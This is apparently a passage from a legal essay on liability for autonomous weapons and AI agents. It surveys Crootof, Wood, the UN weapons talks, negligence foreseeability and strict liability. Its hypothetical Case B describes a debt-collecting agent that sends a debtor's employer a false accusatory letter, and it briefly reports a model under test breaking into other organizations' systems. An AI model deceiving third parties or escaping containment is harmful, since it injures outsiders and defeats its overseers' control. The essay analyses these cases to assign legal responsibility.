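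The *combatant* analogy applies to the machine the ideas of training, the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and *command responsibility*, which makes commanders liable if they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This analogy exaggerates the machine's independence. Military training relies on common sense and an ordinary moral upbringing, which a machine lacks. An operator may also be able to switch the machine to a mode that leaves the decisions to a person, but a commander cannot do this with a soldier. Command responsibility also doesn't help in the hospital case, because the machine had no criminal intent and punishing it would not deter anything.

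Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers because child soldiers can also act unpredictably without being criminally liable. But the rules on child soldiers exist to protect children from war. Machines don't need that protection, so the rules have no purpose when applied to them.

In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a summary of her argument for the website Just Security, Crootof wrote that animal combatants may be the closest match for autonomous weapons. In the Second World War, armies trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Such a dog acts on its own and its trainers can change its behaviour, but it cannot learn the law of war or form the mental state that a war crime requires. She argues that the comparison still overstates how independent the machine is. It is also of little legal use, because the law of war has almost no rules about animals that fight, although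 civil courts have long-standing rules about dangerous animals.

Her objections to the first two analogies are stronger, because those analogies would apply rules that give wrong or incomplete answers. The last two fail mainly because the relevant rules were made for another purpose or hardly exist, but that doesn't make the analogies bad descriptions of the machine.

### New law and "war torts"

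Crootof concluded that states need new law. She accepted that existing rules cover most of the autonomous weapons in use, but expected those rules to fail as machines became more independent and took unfamiliar forms. All four analogies suggest a single physical object, but a navy might launch thirty small drones that coordinate with one another. Each drone would pass legal review on its own, but together they might amount to a new way of fighting. An autonomous weapon could also be a computer virus, which has no physical form. She proposed a new treaty, perhaps a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters", to cover everything that fights but is not a traditional weapon or soldier.

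To deal with cases like the hospital, Crootof had argued two years earlier, in an article called "War Torts", that states should be strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. Other writers wanted to extend criminal liability. Jens David Ohlin suggested a graduated scheme for commanders, and Geoffrey Corn suggested making the official who procures a weapon responsible for what it does. Crootof replied that convicting commanders for what they could neither predict nor punish would abandon the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt.

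War torts resemble the strict liability of people who use explosives, since the state chose to introduce the danger. The state would be liable whether the machine is more like a bomb or a soldier. The survivors of the hospital would receive money but would still have nobody to blame. States would also have to agree to a rule that makes them pay their enemies.

### The case for existing law

Wood thinks the existing rules on weapons and their users are enough. International humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects people in armed conflict, "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a child, and the law does not require it to. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker aimed at, what precautions they took, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain.

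He illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. The building usually contains five to ten civilian workers, and the target is important enough that the law would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognizes uniforms well but weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Since attackers must minimize civilian deaths, Wood concludes that the law would require them to use the drone.

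Wood rejects the objection that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. The attacker has the same target and knowledge in both cases. The drone does not attack anybody in the legal sense, because attacks are acts and only agents act. Autonomous weapons merely "execute processes" that a person started, like a guided missile after launch.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Psychological research suggests that soldiers under fire often fall short of this ideal. If so, a machine that sometimes mistakes a civilian for a fighter may still do better than the soldiers it replaces. This is a reason to allow such machines, but it leaves open who should answer for their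 mistakes.

Wood's example is convincing because the attacker knows what the drone will get wrong. The hospital case is harder because nobody expected the weapon to strike it. Wood's general answer is that the less predictable a system is, the fewer missions it may lawfully be used for. That is good guidance for an officer before the launch. But as Wood explains, the law judges officers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an officer who launched carefully would not be at fault. Saying that the machine only executed a process means that the machine is not to blame either, but it doesn't identify who is.

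Wood and Crootof therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wood mostly asks when an army may use an autonomous weapon, while Crootof also asks who is liable when a lawful use goes wrong.

### The United Nations talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one country can block them. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, an expert group met in March and again from August 31 to September 4, 2026, and adopted its final report by consensus. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide in November whether to start negotiating binding rules.

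A clear majority of states had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and early on November 21 states replaced it with "elaborate". They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Israel also opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). As of December 2026, states plan more talks but have no treaty on autonomous weapons and have not agreed that there should be one.

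The drafts treat these systems as weapons under human responsibility. The expert group's *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that can together identify, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters. The draft also says that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this point in *Box V* (2026), its statement to the March session.

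A later and more detailed draft, from July, would have prohibited using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequate predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called the draft a sufficient basis for a treaty in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but wanted two additions.

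One was a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost exactly how the 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine. The other would have limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. It is a lawful target while carrying them, but it may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

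Løvold describes the report that the group adopted in September as heavily watered down. The report kept references to human judgement and control, but according to a UN transcript, Türkiye understands that these set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over the weapon. Governments can therefore agree that people remain responsible without agreeing on how closely anyone must supervise the weapon.

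### What carries over to civilian agents

Under the law of war, a machine that selects its own targets can still be a weapon. But a military system is built to do harm and has a commander, while a general-purpose AI agent has neither a harmful purpose nor a commander by default. In Case A, the user provides something like both by ordering the agent to harass a debtor. In Case B, the user only wants to be paid, and nobody is in command while the agent works overnight.

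Article 36 reviews carry over to AI agents better as a method than as a legal test. Reviewers of a weapon know what harm it is supposed to do and can ask whether that harm is lawful. Nobody intends a general-purpose agent to do any particular harm, so its developer has to search a much wider range of possible behaviour. Crootof's advice to approve a system only for conditions like those it was tested in still makes sense. If a developer has tested an agent only on email, the results are weak evidence of what it will do when it controls someone's heating.

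A commander's duties could serve as a partial model for users. Wood expects soldiers to learn what a system does badly and to limit where and how long it operates. A user could give the agent a list of people it may contact and require approval for anyone else. But soldiers have training, and armies have test results and legal advisers, while the user in Case B has only a product page. It would be unfair to assume that the user knows as much.

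Wood's comparison with the bomb does not apply to civilian agents. A commander may lawfully launch an attack expected to kill civilians if the military advantage is great enough, but a creditor has no similar permission to harm bystanders. A low error rate can help make a military attack lawful, but for the user of a civilian agent it would mainly be evidence of reasonable care, and it would not be a defence under strict liability.

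War torts would also need changes to cover civilian agents. A state decides to field an autonomous weapon, commands the people who use it and can afford to compensate the victims. With a civilian agent, the developer, the deployer and the user each have only part of the knowledge and control, so adapting Crootof's rule would require deciding which of them pays.

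## Legal arguments about foreseeability

Like the law of war, negligence law judges people by what they could reasonably have known beforehand. If the debtor in Case B sues, the user and the developer will argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's false letter to the employer. The debtor will reply that anyone could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent might hurt somebody while trying to collect a debt. Both claims can be true because they describe the same event in different amounts of detail, and courts have no fixed rule for how much detail to use.

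### Describing the harm

*Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) compares two British cases in which explosions burned people. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a worker left a manhole open and unattended, with warning lamps beside it. Children dropped the lamps into the hole and set off an explosion. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but it was easy to foresee that a lamp might burn a child, and the House of Lords thought that was enough for liability.

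In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, which exploded and burned an employee. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because the foreseeable danger was burns from splashing, and these burns came from an explosion. If the judges had described the danger as burns from molten liquid, the employee could have won.

Huberman thinks both approaches may be plausible. In Case B, the debtor's lawyer would cite *Hughes* and argue that the agent foreseeably harmed an outsider while pursuing its goal. The developer's lawyer would cite *Doughty* and argue that nobody could have foreseen this false letter to this employer.

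### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts can ask about foreseeability at three stages of a negligence suit, and the description matters differently at each.

At the *duty* stage, a judge decides whether the defendant had any obligation to take care towards people like the victim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) describes three approaches. Courts in Oregon in effect presume foreseeability at this stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty, but strong policy reasons can defeat it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. A New York judge who asked whether the developer could have foreseen a letter to an employer might dismiss Case B at this stage.

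The debtor also faces an obstacle unrelated to AI. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss, which may include lost wages. Suppose the judge lets the claim go ahead anyway.

At the *breach* stage, a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. Many courts use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The debt collection agent from the earlier example makes a false accusation in one of every 200 jobs. If each accusation costs the debtor $20,000, the expected loss is $100 per job. If having the agent ask permission before contacting third parties would prevent the accusations and cost $5 of the user's time per job, leaving out that safeguard is careless under this formula.

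The jury does not need to know whom the agent would write to. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally careless because they create the same risks.

At the *proximate cause* stage, the jury usually decides whether the harm is closely enough connected to the carelessness. Weston Kowert's *Texas Law Review* note *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* distinguishes two ways of deciding this. Under the *array-of-risks* approach, the harm only has to be among the risks that made the conduct careless. Under the *refocused-breach* approach, the risk of that harm must be enough by itself to make the conduct careless.

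Suppose that the agent sends a false letter to an employer in only one of every 5,000 jobs. On the array-of-risks approach, which Kowert calls the modern trend, the debtor wins because such letters are among the false accusations that the safeguard would have prevented. The refocused-breach approach considers only letters to employers, and almost any act becomes improbable if one describes it in enough detail. The expected loss from these letters is $4 per job, less than the $5 safeguard, so the debtor loses, although the agent, the safeguard and the injury are the same.

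### Foreseeing only the category

Herbosch argues that unpredictability is much less of a problem than many scholars think, because negligence law requires only that a *category* of harm be foreseeable. He would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent at all, including whether it was suitable for the job and whether anyone supervised it. Where close supervision is impractical, the decision to use the agent becomes the main issue. In Case B, a court would then focus more on the user's decision to leave the agent alone with an email account all night than on the letter.

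Herbosch's argument assumes "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks and fails in ways that are easy to list, such as misreading a scan or crashing a car. He accepts that with more autonomous systems, even the category of harm might be unpredictable. An agent with access to email and the web does many kinds of work, so its possible failures are harder to list. But the ways to hurt someone by email are limited, and false accusations are an obvious one.

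Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also thinks that existing tort doctrines are adequate for AI. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and *alignment failures*, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. She sees little difficulty with foreseeability in the first two. Alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, since experts keep warning about them, but a specific failure is extremely hard to foresee. Lior wants courts to describe these failures in general terms, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their products anyway. If courts required a more detailed description, companies could use the alignment problem as an excuse every time.

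Case B is close to an alignment failure, since the user wanted the money but not the lies. Lior sees no need to change the law, because the Restatement already leaves the level of generality to "judgment and common sense". This flexibility means two juries could reach opposite verdicts about the same letter. According to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior herself thinks AI makes both foreseeability and causation less clear.

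Yao replies to Lior that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care but not to divide the fault. The user and the developer could both have foreseen that the agent might hurt an outsider, so describing the harm broadly makes it easier to hold both liable. A court would still have to decide how much each should pay.

A more serious objection to broad descriptions is that a category that includes every harm no longer limits liability. Lior takes a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system destroys the world to make paperclips, as evidence that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a thought experiment is enough to make a harm foreseeable, hardly any harm is unforeseeable. Huberman explains that negligence and strict liability differ in how broadly the law describes the risk. Under a broad enough description, the activity itself becomes the wrong, however careful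 the defendant was.

If the foreseeable risk is defined as "the agent harms an outsider", liability would be broader even than strict liability for blasting, which did not cover the frightened mink. It would be strange if a developer who is liable only for negligence were responsible for a wider range of harm than a blaster.

The objection succeeds against that description, but courts can choose one in between, describing the harm by reference to the precaution the defendant should have taken. Requiring permission before the agent contacts third parties guards against damaging messages to employers, relatives and neighbours, such as the letter in Case B. If the agent instead sent the debtor a polite reminder, and the debtor crashed a car while reading it, the agent would again have harmed an outsider while pursuing its goal, but the permission requirement was not meant to prevent that kind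 of accident. On this approach the debtor has to say what the user or the developer should have done differently, which keeps the claim within negligence.

### An agent's act as a superseding cause

A developer might accept that the harm was foreseeable in general terms but argue that the agent's own act was a superseding cause. Kowert discusses this argument for learning systems and concludes that it is unlikely to shield developers completely.

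He quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that a zoo that lets a tiger out cannot escape liability by blaming the tiger for the mauling. The zoo has a duty to keep the tiger in because tigers maul people. Similarly, a developer who should have restricted an agent because it might lie cannot use the lie as an excuse.

In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a man into a container of boiling liquid, and he sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court held that the contractor did not have to anticipate exactly how the accident would happen, and it left foreseeability to the jury. Kowert expects developers to fail for the same reason if they argue that they could not predict exactly how their software would react.

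The letter in Case B is not a responsible person's free choice, and if one job in 200 produces a false accusation, it is not an extraordinary event either. The suggestion Kowert discusses also concerns software that keeps learning from its new owner. An agent changes less if its model stays fixed after training, although it still responds to its user's instructions and to whatever it reads.

English law gives the developer a better argument. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), careless officers let young offenders escape, and the offenders damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen". In a 1981 case, Lord Justice Oliver suggested that the later act might sometimes have to be almost inevitable. Huberman asks whether the same standard would apply to a machine's act. If so, the developer in Case B could avoid liability,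 because an act that happens in one of every 200 jobs is not very likely.

But Oliver was talking about the free acts of responsible people, whom the victim can sue instead, and an AI agent is not a responsible person.

Kowert expects most courts to use *comparative fault*, under which a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the blame. This could work in Case B if the employer was also careless, for example by firing the debtor without checking the accusations. But the agent has no money, so any percentage assigned to it would come out of the debtor's compensation. The jury would therefore have to divide all of the fault among people and companies.

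### Unpredictability by choice

Abungu argues that developers choose unpredictability, whereas much of this debate treats it as something that happens to them. He builds on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about *abstraction*, the engineering practice of defining a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. When engineers decide what to ignore, they also make an implicit claim about what they are responsible for.

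According to Abungu, AI developers make two choices that make their systems unpredictable. They choose opaque neural networks with billions of parameters over decision trees or sets of rules, which people could read, because the networks perform better. They also make systems autonomous by not specifying every step. In reinforcement learning, for example, they define a reward and let the model find its own way to obtain it. Abungu concludes that it would be unfair to let developers avoid liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered for performance and commercial success.

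He answers three objections:

- Opacity may be an intrinsic property of advanced AI. Abungu replies that different design choices could reduce it significantly.
- AI companies invest heavily in making their models easier to understand. He sees this as a late attempt to deal with a problem that their own choices created.
- The whole industry uses the same methods, which suggests that they are reasonable. He points out that courts have often found a common practice careless.

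Abungu's first reply is the weakest, because no readable set of rules could do what a modern agent does. Often the only alternative to an opaque agent is no agent, and Abungu writes that developers' design choices are the reason the technology works as it does. His argument about autonomy is stronger, because nobody needs to understand the neural network to make an agent ask permission before it writes to strangers.

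Shrestha's 2021 article *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* instead treats harms from an AI system's individual judgment as products of human influence rather than human design. In Case B, this view might direct attention to what the user told the agent. But the developer also influenced the agent's judgment by training it, so the distinction does not clearly help the developer.

Abungu also relies on cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had made the facts hard to prove. In one of them, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a companion, who could not prove which of them had hit him. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The case supports Abungu only in part, because both hunters had clearly been careless, whereas he would help the victim before anyone has shown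 that the developer was careless.

His proposal has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the existing rules where these already favour victims, as in Oregon.
2. Courts that examine duty in great detail, as New York's do, should use broad categories instead. They should treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent. Courts that begin by presuming a duty should let policy reasons defeat it only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.
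3. Juries should continue to decide breach and proximate cause on the facts of each case.

Abungu illustrates this with a hospital that lets an agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under an approach like New York's, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular error, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the claim would reach the jury because the death was a personal injury resulting from a malfunction or misalignment. The patient's family would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

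The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage, partly because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that tort law also exists to compensate victims. He adds that making claims easier could encourage developers to build more transparent systems. This is plausible when a company can choose between designs, but making claims easier would do little about dangers that no available design avoids.

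The proposal covers only personal injury suits against developers under American negligence law. It applies only to highly autonomous agents, meaning those that carry out multi-step tasks or write and run their own code. The agent in Case B is autonomous enough, but lost wages are not a personal injury, and neither are burst pipes if the agent shuts off the heating. But Abungu counts injuries to mental well-being as personal injuries, so a debtor who developed serious depression might qualify.

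Abungu leaves proximate cause alone because he thinks juries already treat both sides fairly there. A jury could therefore still define the harm broadly, as "damaging messages to third parties", or narrowly, as "this letter to this employer", and the choice could decide the case. Abungu acknowledges that his argument has implications for proximate cause too. If developers should not benefit at the first stage from unpredictability that they created, it is hard to see why they should at the last.

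### When the developer took due care

On *corrective justice* theories, tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the loss that the wrong caused to a particular victim. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) explains that on this view, causing harm without wrongdoing is not a tort. Suppose that the developer tested the agent thoroughly and added every reasonable safeguard, but the agent sent the letter anyway. An agent has no legal duties of its own, so if nobody designed or used it carelessly, the law would treat the harm much like a natural event, and the debtor would bear the loss.

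Running a foreseeable risk is not always wrong, which is a good reason not to hold a careful developer liable based on a broad description of the risk.

Huberman still wants the debtor to be compensated. People deploy machines on purpose and for their own benefit, which is not true of natural disasters. It would also be odd if someone who might be liable for doing a task could avoid liability by giving it to a machine. He therefore proposes a form of vicarious liability. A court would ask whether the machine's outward behaviour met the standard expected of a reasonable person. If it did not, whoever deployed the machine would be liable for harm it caused in the course of its deployment.

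He draws on *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken member of the Coast Guard turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay even though his specific act was not foreseeable, because sailors regularly crossed the dock drunk and the court saw such damage as a characteristic risk of seafaring. By analogy, false accusations might be a characteristic risk of using AI agents to collect debts.

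Under Huberman's proposal, a claimant would not have to show that the deployer was careless, but a court would still have to decide whether to describe the characteristic risk as false accusations, pressure on debtors or mistakes in general. The court would also have to treat software as able to commit a tort while denying that it is a legal person. Huberman accepts this and calls such machines "pure legal agents".

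*Just Strict Liability* argues that the wrong lies in the decision to delegate. People who have AI deal with others for them give up the ability to provide authentic care, the article claims, so even reasonable delegation is a failure in a relationship and calls for compensation. This explains why a careful user might owe the debtor something. But it is hard to accept that the user failed the debtor merely by using an agent, especially if a human debt collector would have been more likely to lie.

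### Gun sellers and developers

A gun seller can foresee the type of harm at least as well as an AI developer can, since everyone knows that some buyers shoot people. But the buyer decides whether to shoot, and the seller can rarely tell which buyer will commit a crime.

The developer in Case B may find the particular harm harder to foresee, but it trained the agent that selected the employer, could test it on thousands of imaginary debts, and could limit whom it contacts. Its influence is weaker if another company has modified the agent or the user runs a downloaded copy. Even then, the developer had a chance to study the agent's behaviour before releasing it, while a gun seller has no comparable way to study what a stranger will do. A developer that failed to foresee false accusations because it never tested the agent on debt collection would be using its own carelessness as an excuse.

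## Legal arguments for and against treating AI like guns or explosives

To win a negligence suit, the debtor in Case B has to show that somebody was careless. Several writers would drop that requirement and make AI developers pay for harm as companies that blast with explosives do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would keep negligence but make it easier for some victims to prove.

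### A danger that care cannot remove

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil puts developing frontier AI (the most capable models) in the same class as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable precautions.

Weil developed the argument in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. In negligence cases, courts consider whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution. Weil thinks they rarely consider whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. Economists illustrate this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but no court would call the choice careless if the driver drove well. A driver who had to pay for every accident would take the long route only if the view was worth the risk. According to Weil, some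 harm from AI comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A victim of such behaviour would lose a negligence suit because they could not name a precaution that the developer left out.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that a victim may be unable to prove that harm from AI was foreseeable, because AI companies admit that they do not fully know what their systems can do. Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software favoured White patients over Black ones, and Henson concludes that using it may count as abnormally dangerous. This is a weak example of a danger that remains however careful the user is, because a hospital can check the software's past choices for bias. Henson would also delete two of the factors, common usage and whether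 the activity suits its location. Without the common usage factor, a court would have less reason to treat AI differently from driving.

Henson models compensation on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. Each operator must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator in the industry pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. After a serious enough accident, operators give up their usual defences, so victims only have to prove that the accident caused their losses. Henson would apply strict liability only to injuries to people, land or personal property. That would cover damage from burst pipes, but probably not wages a debtor lost because of a false letter.

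Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) in July, shortly after an OpenAI model under test broke into other organizations' systems. He argues that safeguards for such models will always be imperfect, so some risk to computer networks will remain whatever companies do. He suggests that a victim could recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or its user. Under his proposal, judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires.

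He concedes that the case is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury and property damage, and the harm from hacking is usually lost money or stolen data. He thinks that courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage, or that state legislatures could act instead.

Porcaro calls the OpenAI incident a "perfect example", but he writes that the company tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the victims might win an ordinary negligence suit. The incident would support the explosives rule better if the model had escaped despite every reasonable safeguard.

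### Who should pay for a shooting?

An economic argument for making companies pay compensation starts with guns. After a school shooting, the law could require the shooter, the shop that sold the gun or the company that made it to pay. Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, argues that the choice would hardly matter if everyone could bargain easily and pay what they owed. If shops had to pay, for example, they could require customers to buy insurance. Insurers would then charge dangerous customers more or turn them away, so the people most likely to shoot someone would still bear the cost.

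The bargaining fails when the person who owes the money can't pay it, or is *judgment-proof*, as economists say. Most school shooters could never compensate their victims, and a law requiring them to buy insurance would not help if they stole the gun. A gun shop that owes nothing for shootings also has no special reason to protect its stock from thieves. Erdil therefore recommends holding the largest company involved liable for products capable of enormous harm. He accepts that this favours big companies over small ones. For smaller harms, he would hold liable whoever can most easily prevent them, usually the user.

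*Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI* similarly proposes that gun sellers should have to know their customers and insure the public against damage those customers could not pay for. American law does nearly the opposite, since the 2005 Act protects gun makers and sellers from most claims over such damage.

Erdil concludes that people disagree about AI liability mainly because they disagree about how much damage AI will do. If the harassment in Case A costs the debtor $20,000, his reasoning clearly favors holding the user liable, because many users could pay that and the user can prevent the harm by not ordering it. Case B is less clear. The harm is just as small, but the developer may be able to prevent it more easily than thousands of separate users can, by making the agent ask permission before it contacts third parties.

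One difficulty with making the company pay is that strict liability can be an expensive way to compensate people. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* points out that many victims already have health insurance. If companies buy liability insurance for the same injuries and pass the cost on, the public pays twice, and could end up worse off even if AI becomes somewhat safer.

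The other problem is that Erdil's analysis counts the harm a product does to outsiders but not the benefits. A gun in one house may deter a robbery next door, and nobody pays the manufacturer for that. Ramakrishnan makes this kind of benefit central to his case against strict liability for AI.

### Misuse and benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan asks what would happen if developers had to pay whenever somebody misused a model. Suppose a model is so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Or suppose it makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can infect more computers. The model contributed to the crime in both examples, but he thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay just for that.

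He raises the same objection about cases where another organization modifies a model. If a university carelessly adapts one to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is harmed, the university should pay rather than the original developer, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its developer would struggle to insure against all of them. Courts have relied on a similar concern about insurance to protect companies whose non-defective components ended up in other companies' dangerous products.

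Strict liability also makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while outsiders keep much of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, a developer would earn 10 from releasing a model, but the expected harm to other people is 12 even with due care. The developer would expect to lose 2, so it has a reason not to release the model even if outsiders would gain more than 2, because nobody pays it for those gains.

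| | Outsiders gain 15 | Outsiders gain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of release | 10 + 15 − 12 = 13 | 10 + 1 − 12 = −1 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | 10 − 12 = −2, so no release | 10 − 12 = −2, so no release |
| Developer's result under negligence | 10, so release | 10, so release |
| Strict liability plus a subsidy equal to outsiders' gain | 10 + 15 − 12 = 13, so release | 10 + 1 − 12 = −1, so no release |

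When outsiders gain 15, strict liability prevents a release that would have left people better off by 13 in total. When they gain only 1, the release leaves people worse off by 1, but negligence permits it because a developer that took due care pays nothing for the harm. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on how much outsiders gain from AI.

The traditional answer to complaints about the cost of strict liability came from an English judge in 1880, who said that if the owner of a dangerous machine cannot earn enough from it to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. That is true only if the machine's benefits to outsiders are smaller than the shortfall. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which protect even people who never buy them, and which liability has probably driven off the market in some cases.

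Some uses of AI benefit outsiders more than others. A model that finds security flaws can protect millions of people who never use it. An agent that collects debts mostly benefits the creditor, who pays for it, so the argument is a much weaker defense for the developer in Case B.

### Could subsidies solve the problem?

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell accept that some activities benefit outsiders. They would still make developers pay for all the harm they cause, and have the government reward the benefits separately through grants, tax credits or prizes. The last row of the table shows that this works perfectly if the subsidy equals the outsiders' gain.

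Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the right amount. The calculation would be hard even for cars, and general-purpose models have far more uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

Ramakrishnan's second reply is that a subsidy for releasing a model does not affect what the model will do afterwards. Suppose the government pays the developer 15 for the release. A user then asks for code that is probably for a harmless purpose but could help a hacker. If the developer must pay for any attack, it has a good reason to make the model refuse, and it keeps the subsidy either way. The same would happen with questions about safe doses of a common medicine. To correct this, the government would have to subsidize particular capabilities in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks legislators are unlikely to attempt this and officials would find it very hard to manage.

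The second reply is stronger, because negligence also requires someone to estimate benefits. A jury cannot decide whether a risk was reasonable without some idea of what society gained from it. But a jury considers one decision after one injury, while a subsidy office would have to value thousands of uses in advance.

### A narrower rule for dangerous capabilities

A defender of the explosives rule could limit it to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, and exclude ones like sending email quickly. Ramakrishnan objects that this still fits poorly with existing law, because courts usually don't apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things and the Third Restatement excludes activities in common usage. He argues that it will become harder to call the activity uncommon as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. He quotes an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic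 co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

The point about sellers is somewhat convincing, although it is weaker for a developer that runs the agent on its own computers. The point about common usage is less convincing, because even twenty companies with models that can design pathogens would be far fewer than the people who drive. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a legislature could ignore both restrictions.

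He also thinks the line would be hard to draw. The ability to attack a power grid without human help might be abnormally dangerous. It is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, would qualify. Courts would have to compare how much harm each ability was likely to do, as they already do in negligence cases. Strict liability also would not account for the benefits of releasing a model. Once attackers can get such models, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers.

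### Damage that no company can pay for

Erdil would make the largest company pay because it has the most money, but he admits that even a large company could not pay for the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a company too little reason to be careful in such cases, because it cannot lose more than it owns. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety plans. The totals below follow from his figures.

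| Cost of safety plan | Remaining chance of disaster | Plan plus company's own expected loss | Plan plus expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about money picks the first plan, although it is by far the worst for everyone else. Under negligence, a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If a court would accept the $50 million plan as reasonable, that plan costs the company $50 million in total, less than the first plan.

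Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the third plan, but on his own figures the incentive is too small. Even if a court would accept nothing less than the $200 million plan, the company does better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, at a total cost of $60 million. Henson's shared insurance could make more money available, and insurers might demand better precautions. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone cannot deal with such disasters, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

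### When the release itself is careless

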